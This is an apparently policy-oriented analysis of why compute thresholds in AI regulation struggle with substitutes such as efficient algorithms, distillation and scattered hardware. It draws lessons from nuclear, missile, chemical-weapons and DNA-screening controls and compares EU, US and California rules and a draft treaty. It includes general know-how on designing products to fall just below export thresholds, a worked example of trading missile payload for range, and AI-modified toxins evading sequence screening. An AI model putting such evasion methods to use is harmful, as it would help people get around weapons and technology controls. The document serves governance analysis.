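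The formula's weights are imperfect. Uranium at 20% has already had about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%, yet the formula gives each kilogram of uranium-235 in it less than a quarter of the value it would have at 90%. The formula is still usable because a laboratory can measure enrichment from a small sample, and any competent laboratory will get the same answer. To measure algorithmic efficiency, an enforcer would need the developer's code and data, and would have to run comparisons against the reference method. The result would still vary with the benchmark and the size of the runs. This kind of formula can therefore be used for chips but not, for now, for algorithms. The reporting duty beneath the formula is easier to copy, since a developer can report a run without anyone agreeing on its weight.

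### Range, payload and the missile trade-off

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a 1987 arrangement among supplier countries, sets its main thresholds at a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km. The payload figure was meant to represent the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Rockets and drones that meet both thresholds fall in Category I, and the MTCR guidelines set a strong presumption of denial for their export.

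Payload and range are interchangeable up to a point, because a lighter missile flies farther. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) therefore requires governments to "take account of the ability to trade off" the two. The effect follows from the standard rocket equation, with a simplified formula for range:

speed = exhaust speed × ln(launch mass ÷ mass without fuel) − losses

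range ≈ speed² ÷ gravitational acceleration

A missile might have 4,000 kg of fuel, 1,200 kg of structure, an exhaust speed of 2,250 metres per second and losses of 800 metres per second to gravity and air resistance. With a payload of 800 kg, it reaches about 1,670 metres per second and flies 285 km, so a seller could truthfully describe it as having a range under 300 km. With a payload of 500 kg, it reaches 1,920 metres per second and flies 377 km, so it belongs in Category I. Iraq traded payload for range in the 1980s by roughly halving the warhead of the Soviet Scud and enlarging the fuel tanks, which about doubled the range to more than 600 km.

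The annex also defines range as the maximum distance the design allows, with full tanks and the most favourable trajectory, and disregards operational restrictions and the reach of data links. A manufacturer therefore can't bring a missile under the threshold by programming it to stop at 290 km.

A manufacturer can design a missile to fall just below both limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range. Russia advertised an export version of its Iskander missile with a payload of 480 kg and a range of 280 km. The 500 kg limit was also too high to cover chemical and biological weapons, which can weigh much less than a nuclear warhead. Members widened the regime in 1993, and Category II now includes complete rockets and drones that reach 300 km with a smaller payload, according to an MTCR (2017) handbook. Political decisions can also undermine controls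 on items that are clearly listed. *Testimony* from the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks weapons exports, describes how the State Department overrode Pentagon objections and sent rocket casings on the MTCR list back to Brazil after heat treatment.

The missile rules' definition of range is the part that is useful for chips. A chip rule could similarly rate a processor by what its circuits can do, regardless of the speed the manufacturer sets in software. To check that rating, an enforcer would need design files and a laboratory test. The 2022 chip rule applied a narrow version of this idea to reprogrammable links.

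For AI models, the obvious trade-off is between training compute and inference compute. A clause could cover any model that reaches a stated capability when users let it reason for as long as they can afford. But rocket engineers can calculate how much range a rocket gains from a lighter payload, whereas AI developers have to find out by experiment how much inference compute makes up for less training compute, and the answer changes with each new method. To apply the clause, an enforcer would need access to the model and a large budget for running it.

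### "Especially designed or prepared"

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce the materials that can fuel a bomb. A supplier may send such equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material is under safeguards. The treaty doesn't list the equipment, so a group of supplier countries, later known as the Zangger Committee, began meeting in 1971 to draw up a list. Members call it the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards. The committee has described how the list grew (Zangger Committee, 2015).

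Enrichment methods account for much of the growth. Members added a few items of separation equipment in 1978, details of gas centrifuges in 1984, and equipment for gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, in 1990. The largest expansion, in April 1994, added detailed lists for aerodynamic, chemical, laser, plasma and electromagnetic methods.

Iraq had chosen the electromagnetic method 13 years earlier. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* explains that the technology was largely unclassified and within reach of Iraqi industry, and that the main separation equipment was not on suppliers' control lists. Scientists had invented the machines for the American bomb programme of the Second World War, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) described Iraq's choice as a return to the first process to work. Suppliers had focused their controls on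 more advanced methods because no efficient enrichment industry would use this one.

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found an electromagnetic plant that had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, according to *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, an article in *Physics Today*. The article put the total value of Iraq's secret nuclear programme at perhaps $5–10 billion. Iraq was willing to pay for this substitute even though it was slow and so expensive that the control list looked robust when judged by a cost ratio.

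Suppliers also learned that Iraq could buy general-purpose machines and use them to make controlled equipment at home. Such machines are not "especially designed" for nuclear work, so the treaty's wording did not cover them. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a separate dual-use list, which had some 65 items according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group describes the trigger list as illustrative and the dual-use list as definitive, with narrow entries for items that are both "significant" and "controllable".

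The IAEA's *Communications Received from Member States Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1994) has some very precise entries, such as centrifuge rotor tubes between 75 and 400 mm in diameter, made from materials of a stated minimum strength. Its notes are more flexible. One exempts small reactors designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, unless their owner could reasonably modify them to produce significantly more. According to another, an enrichment plant needs so many identical parts that the quantity ordered can indicate what the buyer is building.

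The wording of such a list would greatly affect what it covers in AI. The MTCR defines a "specially designed" item as one with no other function or use. That definition would not cover an H100, because scientists also use it for simulations. The MTCR applies "usable in" to anything suitable for a purpose, which would cover almost every modern processor. The nuclear phrase leaves more room for judgement. An enforcer would need design documents and marketing material, but an order for 10,000 chips with matching network equipment would be better evidence than anything about a single chip.

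A growing list can also cover analog or optical hardware, but only after a delay while officials learn what it can do. The Iraqi case shows that the next substitute may not be new. In AI, the closest equivalent is large numbers of older chips.

### Purpose and the Novichok agents

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Their types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty also has three schedules of named chemicals, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely check.

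The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, and attackers used one in 2018 against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. The agents were not on any schedule, but using one to kill was still illegal under the general purpose criterion.

Adding the missing agents to the schedules made them subject to the treaty's verification system and its strictest declaration requirements, Costanzi Research explains. In November 2019 the treaty's members made the first additions to the schedules since 1997, as Chemistry World reported. In one decision, they adopted a proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands to list two families of chemicals (OPCW, 2019). Defining a family by its shared structure covers many variants, including some that nobody has made.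 The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

On 20 August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the new listings took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill from poisoning. The OPCW later found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed families but was not in any schedule. The general purpose criterion already covered it.

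The criterion didn't prevent either attack, however, and it can do little before a chemical like chlorine is used as a weapon. Every country needs chlorine, for example to treat water, so it isn't on the schedules and Syria could hold it legally. OPCW investigators established its use as a weapon only after Syrian forces had dropped it on people.

A purpose test could work for a company that trains a model to design weapons. An enforcer would look at contracts, training data, internal tests and the customer's identity. Quantities would also help to establish purpose. If a small online shop ordered 50,000 advanced chips for a recommender system, a use that the November 2026 export rule exempts, the size of the order would be a reason to doubt the explanation.

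A purpose test is a poor fit for AI developers' safety duties. A developer may intend only to build a good general assistant and still produce a model that could help a novice make a pathogen. That developer would have no duties under a purpose test.

### Pathogen names and DNA sequences

The United States regulates several dozen "select agents", pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register. Listing agents by name works for a vial of anthrax but less well for companies that make DNA to order, because their customers send a DNA sequence and don't have to name an organism. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built the horsepox virus from DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox was not a select agent, but it is a relative of smallpox, and critics warned that the same approach could recreate smallpox.

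Many DNA companies therefore run software that compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms. US guidance issued in 2023 included a plan to extend screening to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it came from an unlisted organism. A 2024 framework set similar requirements for federally funded research, but an executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it.

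Screening by function works only if the software can recognize the function. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to change the sequences of known toxins and other dangerous proteins while probably preserving their function. Existing screening software missed many of the new versions. After updates, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Similarity to a known sequence is a proxy for function, much as FLOP is a proxy for capability, and both proxies become less reliable as design tools improve. Screening coverage was also a problem. In a 2023 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

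The equivalent for AI is a functional rule, based on what a chip or model can do. It would cover a distilled model, an efficient algorithm or an optical processor without naming any of them. But a DNA company holds the complete sequence before it ships anything, while a chip exporter doesn't know what models its customers will train. A cloud company normally sees chip-hours and network traffic, not code or data. An enforcer would have to wait until the model exists or demand access to the customer's work in progress. Waiting would lose the early warning that made compute attractive to regulators, and demanding access would make supervision much more intrusive.

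Testers also need to know which abilities to look for. Biologists have catalogued thousands of genes that make pathogens harmful. AI researchers have tests for some dangerous skills, but no comparable catalogue. A model can also fail a test for a skill it has because the tester used the model badly.

### Catch-all controls

A catch-all control covers unlisted items if the supplier knows of a prohibited use or user, or if officials tell the supplier of one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all control to its guidelines in 2004 to give members a legal basis for stopping unlisted goods that are or may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme.

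Article 4 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation is a broader example. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted dual-use item if the authorities have told it that the item is or may be intended for certain uses. These include chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, missiles that could deliver them, and military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states can extend this duty to exporters that have grounds for suspecting such a use.

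This would cover a shipment of unlisted processors to a weapons laboratory, but not the same shipment to a commercial AI company training a general-purpose model, unless officials could connect the model to one of the listed uses.

The US supercomputer rule of October 2022 avoids that difficulty by defining the prohibited use by the machine's scale. Exporters need a licence for many chips and computer parts that are otherwise free to export if they know the items are for a supercomputer in China, even if they don't know what it will calculate. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high.

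The rule could reach even Nvidia's H20, which performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second. About 4,500 H20s in one hall would count as a supercomputer under the 32-bit test, while the 64-bit test would require 100,000. The catch-all therefore contains a numerical threshold, which has two familiar weaknesses. It doesn't count the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI relies on, and an operator can avoid it by spreading the same machines through a larger space.

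Knowledge was harder to prove. Any sale of H20s for a large enough cluster could have needed a licence, but officials would have had to show what the seller knew about the buyer's building plans. In April 2025, the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 by letter. Nvidia said the stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter itself gave the seller the required knowledge, so officials no longer had to prove it.

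American law makes knowledge easier to prove by defining it to include awareness of a high probability. A court can also infer knowledge if an exporter deliberately ignored warning signs or avoided finding out. This helps against careless sellers, but a skilled buyer can still hide the purpose of a purchase. Iraq concealed the purpose of its electromagnetic equipment from foreign suppliers, so a catch-all based on their knowledge might have missed the equipment, as the trigger list did. Declared purposes were also unreliable. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, the US Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, most of them dual-use goods with a claimed civilian purpose.

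Catch-all controls are easier to apply to compute than the other open-ended forms, because American chip rules already use them. They can cover gaming cards, older chips and analog processors that no performance threshold captures. Other companies hold most of the evidence an enforcer needs: orders for network equipment, power contracts, delivery addresses and cloud bills. Ansari points out that chip export controls assume officials can check the end use after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either.

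### Certainty against durability

A numerical threshold lets an exporter work out before a sale whether it needs a licence, and lets a prosecutor prove a violation from a data sheet and a shipping record. However, engineers can design products to fall just within the threshold, and technology can overtake it, as it overtook the computer limits of the 1990s. The general purpose criterion has needed no amendment since 1997, but applying it requires proving what somebody intended, often after the harm has occurred.

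How long a rule lasts depends less on whether it uses a number than on whether that number keeps its relation to the danger. The effective kilogram dates from the 1960s and the MTCR's 300 km range threshold from 1987, and both are still in use. Uranium enrichment and rocket flight obey fixed physical laws, so a given enrichment level or range has kept much the same significance. The significance of a FLOP has changed because better algorithms change how much capability it provides.

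The two approaches also burden different people when a product's use is uncertain. A threshold burdens everyone who buys a product above it, including harmless buyers, but no one who buys below it. A knowledge test burdens the seller, who has to investigate customers and may refuse lawful business to be safe. Large chipmakers can afford compliance departments, but small resellers often can't. Officials can shift the burden further with a presumption, as in the foundry rule. They then don't have to prove what a chip is for, but the presumption also covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI.

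The nuclear and chemical systems combine lists with an open-ended test. Inspectors work from lists and quantities because they cannot inspect intentions, while the test prohibits unlisted substitutes. The Novichok case shows why the chemical treaty needed both. The test made the weapon used in Salisbury illegal under the treaty even though it was unlisted, but laboratories did not have to declare making such agents until they were added to the treaty's lists, called schedules.

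How clear a rule must be also depends on the penalty for breaking it. An exporter who faces prison should be able to tell in advance what is forbidden, so export bans need clear limits or written notice from officials. A duty to notify a regulator about an unusual training run can use a looser test, since a mistaken notification means little more than extra paperwork for the developer.

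## Rules designed to adapt

Some compute rules and proposals are meant to keep up with substitution without a new law each time the technology changes. An agency can revise the threshold, or a formula can move it automatically. Legislators can also add triggers besides compute, require tests of what a model can do, regulate the company that develops it, or restrict the research that makes the threshold obsolete.

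### Thresholds that an agency can revise

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it drafts itself after consulting national experts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly and cites this power as an example, because it does not need full parliamentary approval. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.

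If training becomes 10 times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3.2 in six months. If it becomes 3 times as efficient each year, the factor is 1.7. The Commission would therefore have to anticipate this fall when setting the new threshold for it to be right when it took effect.

The article also leaves open whether the threshold should rise with the frontier or fall to keep covering a fixed level of capability. In December 2026 the threshold was still the 10^25 FLOP that legislators chose in 2024.

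Al Ramiah and her co-authors suggest that an expert panel could follow a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous record. If the record for some score fell from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, a proportional cut would lower the European threshold to 2.5 × 10^24. But records are a noisy guide, because one unusually efficient or heavily distilled model can set them. The proposal includes a large safety margin for imprecise tests, and a panel could also wait for several developers to confirm the gain.

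California's SB 53 has a weaker revision procedure. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

Revising a compute threshold helps only with substitutes that change how much capability each FLOP yields. A lower threshold covers models that need less training compute because of better algorithms. It doesn't cover compute excluded from the legal total, such as the compute a finished model uses for long reasoning. To include that compute, officials have to change the definition of what counts.

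### An indexed control on model weights

The most detailed attempt at automatic adjustment was an American export control that officials never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created class 4E091 for the unpublished weights (the parameters that training produces) of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence for every country, except for companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and places. For most others, officials would deny a licence by default. The control also applied to foreign models trained on chips covered by the American rules.

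The agency chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved little. It applied the same reasoning to later models through an index:

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the operations needed to match the best published model

An aggregate of widely used benchmarks would determine which published model was the most capable. If matching it took 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 could be exported freely. Exporters could make this judgement themselves or rely on an opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

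Published models were exempt. The agency knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and concluded that for the time being their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. A company could also train a published model further and keep the result closed, as long as the extra training used no more than the higher of 2 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the number needed to match the best published model. In the example above, that allowance would be 10^26 operations.

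The index had a flaw that matters for any later version. The agency described the exemption as covering closed models less powerful than the best published one, but the legal text compared operations and didn't specify whose methods to assume. Suppose the best published model used 4 × 10^26 operations, and a closed developer with methods four times as efficient used 1.5 × 10^26 to make a more capable model. If officials took "operations needed" to mean what the published model had used, the closed model would be exempt. If they assumed the best current methods, matching the published model would take only 10^26 operations, and the closed model would need a licence.

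In the terms of the 1990s Stanford test, this formula automatically updated the lower bound, the level that governments can no longer control, but left out the upper bound. The threshold would have risen with the best published model even if that model could help someone build a weapon. A Chinese company could also have loosened an American export control by publishing a stronger model. The formula was reasonable if the purpose was to avoid controlling what everyone already had, but it did nothing to stop a particular capability from spreading.

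The same rule raised hardware limits on a timetable. An approved data-centre operator could install up to 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100-equivalents) in a country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. The agency intended these limits to stay about a year behind the largest training clusters. A timetable lets companies plan, but it depends on a forecast, and the agency declined to set limits beyond 2027.

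Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 export rule formally repealed it, and Morrison Foerster lists class 4E091 among the parts removed. So nobody knows how well the index would have worked on real models. Automatic adjustment means officials don't have to make a new decision each time technology changes, but a government can still repeal the rule or decline to enforce it.

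### Several triggers together

Legislators can combine a compute threshold with thresholds for other measures, such as users, revenue or benchmark scores. How they combine the thresholds matters more than which ones they choose. If meeting any one threshold brings a developer under the rule, the developer has to stay below all of them to escape it. If the rule applies only when every threshold is met, staying below one is enough. Nvidia did this when it cut the A800's interconnect speed to escape the 2022 chip rule.

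The EU AI Act uses alternatives. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still count as a systemic risk if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which it can also estimate from cost, time or energy use
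- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

These criteria cover most substitutes. A distilled model trained with a total of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it based on its benchmark scores or business users. The chips used and the number of training sites make no difference. The Commission can also consider the tools a model uses and how independently it works, so it can account for some abilities that come from inference compute.

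The Commission's main difficulty is finding the model, because developers don't have to notify it about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It has to learn about them from public benchmarks, complaints or its scientific panel. User counts exist only after release, and they don't include models that a company keeps for internal use or copies that people download and run themselves. Designation also takes judgement, so a developer can't be sure in advance whether the Commission will act. A designated provider can ask for a new assessment after six months if it has new reasons.

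California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold. Any developer above 10^26 operations has to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. It also has to publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue threshold spares small companies duties they might struggle to meet. However, it doesn't help the rule catch efficient models, and it exempts a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but little revenue.

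The $100 million cost test that New York dropped shows how quickly an additional condition can weaken a compute threshold. At 2024 rental prices, a training run just above 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the test would already have exempted it. Each fall in the price of computing would have raised the effective threshold, even though the number of operations in the statute stayed the same.

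### Capability tests

A rule based on capability applies once a model can do something specified, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. It covers all four kinds of substitute because it applies whatever hardware or method produced the ability, provided testers give the model as much inference compute as its users could.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the abilities of the resulting system, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. Al Ramiah and her co-authors add that tests for known dangers cannot detect unknown ones. They would therefore keep compute as the trigger and use tests to adjust the threshold.

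Developers can reduce the delay by testing during training. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a run. If methods didn't change, a developer would run three tests between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, at 4 × 10^24, 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25. A regulator who relied on this schedule would need to know about the run before the first test, so compute would still have a role in finding developers.

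A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 shows how hard it is to write a capability rule. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the main definition covers AI that equals or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The modification clause helps against substitution because a company couldn't escape the ban by leaving the last stage of fine-tuning to its customers. A new federal agency would monitor frontier models throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

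The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, which critics argue is far too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in their press release that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI. If that is true, the bill would outlaw today's frontier models.

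There is evidence that current models have this trait to some degree. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automation without that qualifier.

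The criticism of the text is sound. "Could lead to" has no clear limit, and the ban on possession would apparently apply to anyone who has downloaded a model with one of the traits. The penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer who trained a model without knowing what it could do might face prosecution. But some of the disagreement is about the bill's purpose. The sponsors want to pause advanced AI development until the new agency has rules in place, so they may not see stopping current frontier work as a mistake. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) sees arguments for a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes the bill for going too far.

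Casar has since suggested a shorter bill against AI that designs and builds better AI. To make the ban workable, legislators would need to specify the research tasks, the amount of human help and the speed-up that would trigger it. Developers would then know what was banned, but they could also aim to score below the threshold, and regulators would have to replace the tasks as AI research changed. A broad definition of capability adapts to new technology because it leaves these details open, but that also makes it a poor basis for a criminal offence.

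### Rules on the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. Whether a company is supervised would depend on characteristics such as its annual spending on AI research and development. Its duties would cover its work as a whole, including how it protects its models and research secrets and how it uses unreleased models internally. Bank regulators similarly examine the whole bank, not only each loan.

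Spending is a broader measure than training compute. It includes chips of every kind, rented or owned, at any number of sites. It also includes failed experiments, synthetic data and the inference compute used in reinforcement learning, whether or not a training threshold counts them. A company that stays at the frontier by replacing one large run with several small ones would still spend a great deal and remain covered. Supervisors could also require the company to detect customers distilling its models, which no threshold on the student model can do.

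A spending threshold can miss newcomers. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion a year. A developer with a budget of $500 million would be well below it, but at the 2024 price could pay about $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP and have $430 million left for staff and experiments. After a year of tenfold algorithmic progress, the same capability would need about $7 million of computing. A spending threshold therefore weakens as algorithms improve, just as a FLOP threshold does. Unlike a FLOP threshold, it also weakens as chips become cheaper.

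Supporters can reply that a small company with a remarkable model usually attracts investment and soon crosses the threshold. That may be true, but the model could no longer be new by then. California's revenue test creates such a delay because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose sales first exceeded $500 million in 2027 would take on the heavier duties only in 2028.

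Some projects have no large developer. The 330 contributors to Pluralis-8B shared the cost of the hardware, and a bigger version could produce a capable model without any participant spending close to $1 billion. A foreign company with no business in the regulating country would also be hard to supervise. Conversely, a spending test could cover companies that invest heavily in self-driving cars or advertising systems but have no frontier model, so the law would have to define which research counts.

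Developer rules are well suited to supervising the few companies that will probably reach new capabilities first, but not to stopping everyone else from reaching them later. A separate capability test for smaller companies would narrow the gap, though it would bring back the problem of finding their models in time.

### Limits on research

Unlike the other designs, which are meant to cope with improving algorithms, the 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would slow the improvement itself. It is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty, and each of the two would have a veto over its technical body.

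The treaty sets three limits on training:

- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Further training of models that predate the treaty may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who see the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list.

Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in monitored sites, and the coalition would track the production and sale of AI chips. Any unauthorized run above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended.

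These limits are harder to avoid than current law. The treaty counts the higher of the actual number of operations and the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, so changing the number format doesn't help. The separate limit for older models would have stopped Cursor's Composer 2, whose additional training used about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 180 times the maximum. The approved list also reverses the usual burden of proof, because inspectors can refuse a new algorithm without first working out how good it is. A new method could escape this check only if it cut the compute for a 10^24 FLOP run by a factor of 100.

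The treaty does not restrict small uses of compute. For example, DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model used less than a tenth of the compute that triggers monitoring. The treaty also permits inference on existing models.

Scher and colleagues argue that these limits can't last unless research slows too. At threefold algorithmic progress a year, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink to a third of its size each year to provide the same protection, falling from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps that give inspectors little warning.

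Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research on more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, on distributed training outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal.

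The scope depends on a very broad definition of AI, which covers any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that takes actions in physical, social or digital settings. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers. They chose it because a treaty limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to develop another route to superintelligence. They also admit that if a new approach needed far fewer chips, the treaty would probably need revision and enforcement could become much harder.

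The definition of hardware is narrower. It covers chips repurposed for AI as well as those designed for it, but only if they are made on a 28-nanometre or newer process. The American company Mythic makes analog AI processors on a 40-nanometre process, so the definition would not cover them. This gap is small today because analog chips can't train large models, and the limits on hardware research would help keep it small.

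The treaty would allow officials to close such gaps quickly. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either government could stop it from becoming permanent. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, they would improve by about 20% in 30 days, compared with more than threefold in the six months that a European delegated act might be delayed.

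The objection about scientific freedom is serious. A ban on teaching and publishing would restrict ideas, and more efficient algorithms and chips also save energy and make useful products cheaper. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here. They cite American law on nuclear secrets, which restricts certain information from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. They also cite the former export controls on encryption, but that example is discouraging because strong encryption spread anyway and the government relaxed the controls.

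Enforcement would start with people. The draft estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview and monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A few of these people could work on a new approach in secret with ordinary computers. Barnett, also at MIRI, warns that governments may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes. Rivals then couldn't confirm that a country was complying, even if it was.

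AI that does research weakens this plan further, because it can replace the people inspectors would be watching. In 2025, when drafting the treaty, Scher and colleagues thought that just running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. METR's November 2026 estimate makes that assumption much less safe. If governments adopted the treaty now, they would probably have to monitor how existing models are used, which the draft tried to avoid because it is more intrusive than monitoring training.

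Of the designs here, only research limits would directly slow algorithmic progress. They would also slow the development of new chips and of methods for training across scattered hardware. However, they would restrict scientific freedom far more than the other designs and require far more international inspection, and no government has adopted them.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Other chips | Scattered hardware | Better algorithms | Uncounted compute | Main weakness |
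|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised or indexed FLOP threshold | Covers digital chips; analog unclear | Total unchanged, but runs are harder to find | Works if officials move it soon enough and in the right direction | Not covered unless the definition changes | Delay and political reversal |
| Compute or another trigger (EU) | Covered | Covered if officials find the model | Covered by designation | Partly covered through benchmarks and tools | Depends on discretion and information |
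| Compute and revenue (California's heavier duties) | As for a FLOP threshold | As for a FLOP threshold | Not covered once the run falls below 10^26 | Mostly not covered | Avoiding one condition is enough |
| Capability test | Covered | Covered if officials find the model | Covered | Covered if tests allow long reasoning | Comes after training; hard to define |
| Rule on the developer | Covered | Covered for one company, not for a loose network | Covers leaders, misses cheap newcomers | Covered as spending | Misses small and new developers |
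| Compute limits with research limits (draft treaty) | Mostly covered; misses chips made on older processes | Restricted, but small secret sites remain possible | Slowed directly | Inference and small distillation runs remain free | Scientific freedom and enforcement |
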